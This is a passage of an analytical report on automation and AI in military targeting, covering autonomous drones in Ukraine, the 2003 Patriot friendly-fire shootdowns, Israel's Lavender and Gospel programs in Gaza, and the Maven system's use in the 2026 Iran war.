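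The Fourth Law, Azhnyuk's company, has a five-step plan for automating its drones. It started with terminal guidance and planned to add automatic bombing, then automatic targeting, then navigation without satellites, and finally automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that with just the first three, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Automatic targeting differs from the other steps because it can replace the pilot's choice of target, even though each step looks like a modest improvement on the one before. DroneXL reports that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets of its long-range drones, which spend hours over civilian areas.

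Ukraine has gone further at least once. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, says a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. This was a single test, about two years before the June 2026 report. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", so its interviewees either hadn't heard of the test or didn't mention it.

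Weapons that search for their own targets existed before this war. Israel's Harpy can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any radar transmitting in a chosen area and frequency range. CEPA, another Washington research centre, argues that the Harpy remains predictable because people set these limits in advance. A radar signal at a particular frequency is also fairly good evidence of a military target, much better than the shape of a van.

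### What investigators found inside the V2U

Russia's V2U, a winged drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms, is the clearest candidate for a weapon that can attack without a pilot. Ukrainian military intelligence disclosed it in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front. The agency said its key feature is the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

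CSIS agrees, with some hesitation. In its study of Russian drones, it concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. *Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U fully autonomous without the "likely", but also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both statements could be true, because CSIS's end-to-end standard requires a weapon to plan its own route and choose how to strike, which the Pentagon's definition of autonomy doesn't.

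The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, and UNITED24 Media reports that an operator could fly this early version manually through a Ukrainian SIM card. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have called off their attacks after launch.

A drone without a modem could still be heading for a building that somebody picked before launch. It could find its way by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as Tomahawk cruise missiles have done since the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. The V2U's Nvidia Jetson Orin computer is powerful enough to recognize objects, but it also handles this kind of navigation. Calibre Defence says only that the drone could identify and attack Ukrainian forces if its makers had trained the software well.

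The software is better evidence. CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an open-source program for finding objects in pictures. CSIS also says the drone recognizes things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them, which is somewhat confusing because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds.

CSIS also cites a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If the software did this without an operator, it chose the targets. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. CSIS infers from images that V2Us may coordinate by recognizing markings painted on each other's wings.

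A Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found a Jetson Orin computer but no antenna, and Nvidia confirmed the computer's identity from photographs, according to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the code and see which types of object the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks.

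Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems like better proof, because pilots could still fly early V2Us, which had the same module. But outsiders have seen the module, whereas the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia.

In Zaporizhzhia, people still made a large part of the decision. The operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, and the software apparently chose which object there to hit. Under the Pentagon's directive, the propane tanks at a single station might count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous even though nobody could stop it. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, its operators may not even choose the site to attack.

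## The Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's long-serving defence against aircraft and missiles. Unlike the operators of a V2U without a modem, its crew can stop an attack that the computer has started, even after the interceptor has launched. Yet during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing all three people on board. British and American investigators examined both cases, so they are some of the best evidence on how well people supervise an automated weapon.

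### How Patriot classifies aircraft and missiles

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew works at screens. The radar tracks each object, and the computer compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different threats. The battery also sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew sees only a symbol for the class that the computer has given the object.

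In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No airliners or fighters fly that high, but many fly at the lower altitudes where Patriot operates.

Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on studies that found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. The army initially instructed crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the army left the war with great confidence in the automatic mode.

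### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. On a Patriot crew's screen it appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

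The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. American investigators found no negligence. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

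The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had passed a check on the ground but had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery couldn't check it because nobody had loaded it into its equipment. A power failure might have stopped the Tornado from sending either the encrypted or the unencrypted code, but the inquiry still counted the battery's missing codes as a contributory factor.

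The crew could have asked someone else about the track, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could also have waited. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the track had been a real missile, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

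The Ministry of Defence doesn't give the battery's engagement mode, but it describes the crew as launching the Patriot, so firing was apparently a human decision. The crew fired to defend themselves against what they took to be an incoming missile. Identifying the object as a missile was a separate decision, and they had almost nothing to base it on except a symbol on their display and the lack of an identification reply.

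### The F/A-18

After a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. This gave commanders what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch, even with the computer in automatic mode.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. In his last email home, White had named avoiding American Patriots as a top concern, UPI (2003) reported. Interference caused the Patriot system to show a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

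The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been and found White's jet.

US Central Command published a somewhat different version. It found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The command's public summary didn't explain how. Hawley's account is more useful because it explains why the launcher fired, though it comes from one person.

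If Hawley is right, the director gave an order that amounted to "fire" without intending it, so nobody decided to shoot. The standby rule was supposed to give people more control, but it worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, didn't want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

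### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot fired on eleven supposed missiles during the invasion, and two of them were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the same two errors amount to roughly one shootdown per 20,000 flights.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot engaged only nine real ballistic missiles. If the system raised one false alarm for every 4,500 flights, about half of its alarms would be false. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a missile alarm even from very accurate software. Because all nine real missiles were ballistic, the only target that Patriot shot down as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified.

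The army had trained its operators to trust the software, and the board thought this training suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were fighting. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot crews were also at risk from friendly aircraft. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, though nobody was hurt.

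### Why people make poor monitors

In 2004 the head of the army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, thinks staying vigilant that way is close to impossible. Automation changes the operator's job from controlling the weapon to watching it, and people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong.

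The operator of a less automated system identifies aircraft all day and so keeps track of what is in the sky. Someone who only monitors an automated system doesn't have to, so when an alarm comes they must first work out what is happening and then decide whether the computer is right, perhaps within a minute. They also get less practice. Hawley calls the software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably, and those are the cases where the operator has to step in. Automation can therefore increase the training operators need.

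After 1991 the army gave operators less training and put less experienced people in its crews. Its own board of inquiry later criticized the training for relying on "rote drills". A crew without enough training can only agree with the computer, so Hawley regards a weapon operated by such a crew as fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

Hawley says a 1992 paper warned the army of all this, and that an investigator later remarked that it had predicted everything that happened. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the army laboratory published the paper only in 2005. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry, which had no earlier prediction to defend, also criticized how the army had taught crews to trust the system.

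*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or included it in operators' training. According to the article, more experienced crews probably wouldn't have made much difference, since they would still have had very little time and information.

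That seems too pessimistic about the Tornado, because the inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize it as friendly. It's more convincing about the F/A-18. A better-trained director might have remembered the mode, but the mistake is easy to make in a system where "ready" can mean "fire".

It is hard to label either accident as human error or system error. In the Tornado case, the software applied its criteria correctly and the crew followed their rules. The problems were in the criteria and rules themselves, which people had written long before, and in a faulty IFF that nobody knew about. In the F/A-18 case, the system malfunctioned by producing a false track and a person made a mistake by giving the order, and White would have survived if either had not happened.

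### What the army changed

After White's death, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The British inquiry led to recommendations to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and ensure that Tornado cockpits warned of any failure.

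The army also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the army's acceptance that the system isn't always right, but doesn't think the changes went far enough. Training wasn't much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

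It is also unclear whether any amount of training would be enough. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, and writes that expecting people to reliably supervise a complex automated system is in many respects unreasonable.

### Missiles that leave no time for approval

The best argument for automatic mode is that a person who must approve every shot may be too slow. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act. A short-range ballistic missile might arrive at 1,500 metres a second, which is 90 kilometres in a minute. If ten arrived in that minute, an officer approving each shot would have six seconds for each, and would probably approve them all.

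Hawley accepts this in *Patriot Wars*. He writes that defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the computer too little can also be dangerous. The restriction imposed after White's death in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", because getting the air force's permission often takes longer than a missile's flight allows. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction could have done.

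A missile that gets through can kill far more people than the two shootdowns did. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud because of a timing error in its software, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths.

Deciding whether to fire also takes much less judgment when the target is a missile. A missile has nobody on board and can't surrender, and few people would object to a standing decision to shoot down any missile heading for a city. Applying that decision is difficult because somebody or something has to determine that the object really is a missile.

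The batteries that killed White were already set to fire automatically only against ballistic missiles. That restriction helps only if the system classifies targets reliably. An extra approval adds little protection if the operator relies on the same wrong classification, so working IFF and links to other radars may matter more.

### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for Houthi missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship's Aegis combat system is highly automated, but investigators attributed the decision to shoot to the captain and found it wrong.

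The captain had bad information for reasons similar to those in 2003. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF was failing and the sailors on watch didn't know. Its data link with other forces was also unreliable, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. The navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies. Having a captain make the decision didn't prevent the error, because the captain relied on much of the same faulty equipment.

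The 2026 war with Iran at first seemed to repeat the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said it was generally accepted that a Kuwaiti Patriot had shot them down, and treated the case as a warning about AI.

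The evidence now points to a Kuwaiti pilot. Sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected, and *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes apparently genuine video of an attack so close that both aircraft are in the same frame. All six Americans survived. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick they had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make this mistake. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion.

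On 4 December another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting", according to Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American fighters lost to friendly fire in this war, including this one. The evidence so far suggests that other aircraft, not Patriot, shot down all of them.

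These losses don't show that Patriot was safe, since the public doesn't know how often its crews nearly fired on friendly aircraft. But they do suggest that such accidents would still happen if a person identified every target. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots visually identified two US Army helicopters over Iraq as hostile and shot them down, killing 26 people.

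## Israel's use of software to name targets in Gaza

In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, a computer program gave Israeli officers the names of suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Some officers spent about twenty seconds on each name, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024). An intelligence officer could, in principle, take days to work out whether a man belongs to Hamas, while a Patriot crew may have a minute to work out whether a symbol on a screen is a missile.

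The Israeli military's Gospel program (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as targets, and its Lavender program proposes people. Sylvia (2025) classes the military's targeting software as decision support.

### How a score becomes a list

The military describes Gospel fairly openly in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which it updated in October 2026. The program combines data from separate sources and suggests objects more likely to be linked to an armed group, which an analyst then looks into. The military first used Gospel in an operation in 2021.

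Lavender is more disputed. According to Abraham's sources, it gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Fortune (2024) repeated this account but couldn't verify it. Such a program learns from data about known members, then looks for other people with similar data. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Israel's tools apparently rely on surveillance of all Gaza's residents, some of it from before the war, but it couldn't document when and where the military used them.

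Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list of targets. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern for a program that is good but imperfect. Suppose a program scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Others listed | Length of list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
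| 60 | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 | 38% |
| 40 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 6,800 | 72% |

At a threshold of 80, the program wrongly lists only about one in a thousand non-fighters. Lowering the threshold to 60 adds 600 fighters and 880 non-fighters, so most of the new names are wrong, although most of the full list is still right. The share of errors grows because the easily recognized fighters are already on the list and non-fighters greatly outnumber fighters. Patriot had the same problem with friendly aircraft and missiles.

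Where to set the threshold depends on how many wrong names the program's users will accept for each right one, so the program can't determine it. One officer told Abraham that the length of Lavender's list kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under the broader definitions, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

Some of those errors may have come from the training data, which reportedly included civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives. A program trained on such examples will tend to give other civil defence workers high scores too, so raising the threshold wouldn't fix the problem.

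### What six intelligence officers described

Abraham's article, published in April 2024 by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war. They said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One officer said they spent about twenty seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

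One person spending twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 names could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If that person spent an hour on each name, the list would take nearly 13 years of eight-hour days without a day off.

The officers knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. That figure reportedly came from a manual check, about two weeks into the war, of a random sample of several hundred people whom the program had marked. Intelligence staff found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists, according to Abraham.

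A random sample is a reasonable way to measure the error rate. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7% and 14%. But they presumably compared the names with intelligence files, so they would have missed anyone whom the files also wrongly linked to Hamas. The result would also apply only to the threshold then used to name targets. If the army later lowered the threshold to get more names, the error rate would have risen, and officers might still have quoted 10%.

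If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were marked by mistake. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

Checking that a target is male would catch some of these mistakes. Suppose 10 names in every 100 are wrong and half of those belong to women. Removing the women leaves 5 wrong names in 95, which roughly halves the error rate. But a program that looks for people who resemble known militants will probably pick mostly men, even when it is wrong. The check would not catch those mistakes, such as a man wrongly named after lending a cousin his phone.

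The officers also described a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked person entered the family home. The army usually attacked at night, when the rest of the family was there too, because people were easier to find at home.

### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In April 2024 it told The Guardian that it has no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people approved for attack.

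The fuller account on its website describes three human decisions. An analyst identifies the target after independently examining the evidence, an authorized intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike. They don't allow an entry in Lavender to be the only basis for treating somebody as a target.

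UPI questioned how much the distinction between a database and a target list matters. Israel says it may attack any member of Hamas's armed wing, so a database of supposed members is close to a list of potential targets.

Some evidence also counts against the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist. In April 2024, The Guardian reported on a video of a senior Israeli officer speaking at a technology conference at Tel Aviv University about a year earlier. The officer described how data science helped to locate terrorists. The talk took place before the war, so it doesn't show how officers used such tools in Gaza.

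*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and finds them partly consistent. Most of the military's reply concerns what its directives require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Even if a directive requires an independent examination, an officer can spend only twenty seconds on it. But the officers said the army had approved this, while the military says its rules forbid it.

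*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that quick approvals probably came from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tiredness. All three can occur without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

### What has come out since

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the military's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about the film, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and that in many cases the person the army was trying to kill turned out not to be in the house. Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers in the film said data from thousands of hacked phones fed the targeting system, and that hearing "daddy's home" on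 a child's phone was enough to trigger an airstrike.

The military responded that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that the witnesses usually knew only the early stages of the process (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, 2026). It also complained that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, which makes them impossible to check (i24NEWS, *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts*, 2026).

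That is a fair complaint about anonymous testimony. The Guardian, which produced the film, says that some of the witnesses took part in the final approval of strikes, and that it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents and other confidential sources. Outsiders can't see those documents. The military has records that could settle much of the argument, but it has not said how often officers overrode the software's recommendations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026).

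The closest available figure comes from unnamed defence officials. Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* reports them as saying that approvers had rejected hundreds of potential targets. This is evidence that some people in the process did refuse targets, but it doesn't give a rejection rate without the total number of targets. The reasons given were expected civilian harm and the possible presence of hostages, so the figure doesn't show how often anyone noticed that the software had the wrong person.

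Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic-processing programs interpreted important slang incorrectly, according to the NZ Herald. If a program's output gives the wrong meaning for a joke between friends, an analyst who reads only that output will misunderstand the joke.

The other large disclosure is a classified Israeli database of dead militants. In 2025, +972 Magazine and its partners compared it with the overall death toll and concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians (*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*). Common Dreams reported that the military confirmed the database exists but disputed the figures. Even if the percentage is right, it doesn't measure how accurate Lavender was, because it covers deaths from every kind of attack and includes civilians killed alongside correctly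 identified fighters, such as their families.

### What the person approving a strike decided

A person approved each strike, and an aircrew or another unit carried it out, so no autonomous weapon was involved by the usual definition. Everyone who describes the process, including its harshest critics, agrees that people were in the loop.

If the six officers are right, though, the approving officer didn't choose the target in any ordinary sense, but let the program's proposal stand. The officer knew the person's name and sex, and perhaps that the score was above the threshold, but had not looked at the intelligence behind it, which would have taken more than twenty seconds. The officer could have stopped the attack, as could others later in the process, but had almost no information that could provide a reason to.

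The officer made a decision, roughly "this is a man on the list, and I see no reason to stop", without judging that the man was a fighter. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, but an officer who doesn't examine the evidence has no way to discover grounds for doubt.

If the military's account is right, the software only suggests where to look, and the analyst examines the evidence independently and makes the decision. The same program could fit either account in different weeks or units, depending on how much time and information commanders gave their staff. Examining the software can't show how much they gave.

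The army had more time to identify its targets than a Patriot crew has. A strike may have to happen soon after somebody comes home, but officers can establish who that person is well beforehand. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. About 54 analysts working eight-hour days could have spent an hour on each. Analysts with the right skills may have been scarce, and they would also have had to examine the targets they rejected. Even so, a large intelligence service could probably have managed this.

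### Whether policy mattered more than the software

The officer with the list was carrying out decisions that commanders had already made. They had decided that junior suspects were worth bombing and that it was acceptable to bomb them at home. They had also set the minimum score for a target and the number of civilian deaths to accept.

The last of these probably had the largest effect. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told reporters that the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014, and about 15 for a low-level one in the Gaza war. The National (2026) quotes a witness in the film as saying, "Twenty Naza became a benchmark."

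The IDF denies that its directives ever gave automatic permission to put a fixed number of civilians at risk. But in a reply to The New York Times, it confirmed that strikes expected to harm more civilians need approval from a higher rank (IDF, 2025). A busy officer could easily come to treat a limit on what they may approve alone as automatic permission, even though it isn't.

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills the named person and four civilians. If every named person is a fighter, 400 of the 500 dead are civilians, or 80%. If 10 of the names are wrong, the share rises only to 82%. If the names are all right but each strike kills fourteen civilians, it rises to 93%. A stricter limit on how many civilians each strike may kill would therefore reduce civilian deaths far more than better software would. The errors still matter, because the 50 people killed in the ten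 mistaken strikes died without any military gain to weigh against their deaths.

In the military's defence, the Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that both sides agree Israel estimated civilian harm before strikes. They disagree about the limits on that harm and how reliable the estimates were. The article also describes how software can reduce harm, for instance by showing that a bomb arriving from one side of a building would send its blast into open ground instead of the house next door.

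Estimates of the civilian toll also depend partly on software, which counts people using drone footage and the phones that connect to nearby cell towers, according to the NZ Herald. A family whose phones have run out of power would presumably be harder to count. A commander may therefore be weighing a target proposed by one program against a civilian toll estimated by another.

The software arguably mattered more than this suggests. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked "Why not 5,000 targets?", according to an Israeli newspaper account cited in Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, argues that AI made up the shortfall, and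 that checking strikes one at a time reveals little about a campaign of thousands. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, arguing that Lavender itself violates the law of armed conflict.

Ben Daniel is probably right that a policy of killing junior suspects at home needs tens of thousands of names and addresses, which would take people much longer to compile by hand. But Netanyahu reportedly replied to the chief of staff, "I don't care about targets", and then ordered that buildings be brought down. A government that wanted that much bombing might have carried it out without any list. The software seems to have made it much easier to carry out the policy as a long series of individually approved strikes, and commanders could have made the list far shorter by raising the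 software's threshold.

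## AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck about 1,000 targets, and one of the buildings it hit was a primary school. US officers prepared the attack with the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and recommends targets, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

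### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Maven began in 2017 as a tool to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google built the first version but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to working for the Pentagon, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Defense One (2026). For most of its history, Maven has relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognizes objects in pictures. It now also supports target intelligence, command and control, and damage assessment, so it covers most of the targeting cycle.

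Suppose a drone films a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Computer vision marks the launcher in the video. An analyst checks the mark against other intelligence, such as intercepted messages and earlier satellite images, and proposes the launcher as a target. The staff then look for an aircraft or missile within range and send the proposal to an officer who can approve it.

If a military database already lists a building as an enemy base, the software can recommend it as a target based on that record, without anyone first having to find it on video.

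Maven's newest component is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* contrasts older military AI, which companies trained for one specific task, with language models inside decision-support systems that combine satellite images, social media and intercepted communications. Computer vision can identify a probable launcher in a picture, while a language model can write a one-paragraph summary of fifty reports about the launcher's location.

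The model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how exactly?* (Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic.) "Target identification" could mean summarizing the file on a known airbase or suggesting a target that no analyst had thought of.

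The two kinds of AI also differ in how easily an analyst can catch their mistakes. The analyst can check a box around a launcher by looking at the picture, but checking a paragraph based on fifty reports means opening the reports, which the paragraph was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Five thousand targets a day

Steckler gives figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. The military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000.

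It isn't clear whether processing a target includes a full check by an analyst and a lawyer or only means moving an entry from one stage to the next. The figures also describe what the system can do, not what the military did with it. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. Israel struck about 430 a day early in the Gaza war.

An average of 342 is 7% of 5,000 and well below the 1,000 that computer vision had already made possible. The language model may therefore have made little difference to how many targets the United States struck, although it may have reduced the number of people needed to prepare them. Aircraft and missiles were probably scarcer than proposed targets. But officers may have processed many more targets than they struck, in which case they rejected most of them.

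These figures cover only the first phase of the war, the 38 days that ended in early April. CNN (2026) reported that the two countries were exchanging strikes again when the war passed six months at the end of August.

The time available to check each target at such speeds depends on staffing, which is assumed here. Twenty reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift would provide 240 hours of review a day, and a hundred would provide 1,200.

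| Targets a day | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 342 (average struck) | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | under 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

Twenty people could review 100 targets a day quite carefully. At 5,000 a day, they would have time to read a summary of each target but not to compare it with satellite pictures. A hundred reviewers would have only 14 minutes per target, or less than five if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to review every target separately.

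At the average rate of actual strikes, though, twenty reviewers would have had 42 minutes per target, over a hundred times the twenty seconds one Israeli officer described. Whether the people using Maven had enough time to review targets depends on how many of them there were and how many targets they had to reject.

Reviewers also don't need to spend the same amount of time on every target. A missile launcher in the open may be gone in fifteen minutes, so a faster system could save the people the launcher's missiles would have killed. A building can wait because it will still be there next week. If Maven saves time on buildings, commanders can use that time to check them properly or to strike more of them.

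Striking more targets produces more mistakes unless the error rate falls. If one target in 1,000 rests on an out-of-date record, a staff that processes 100 targets a day will let through one mistake every ten days on average. At 5,000 a day, it will let through five every day. To keep to one mistake every ten days at that pace, it would have to reduce the error rate to one in 50,000.

### The school in Minab

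The school was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that an American airstrike hit it with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count.

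The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* appeared in September.

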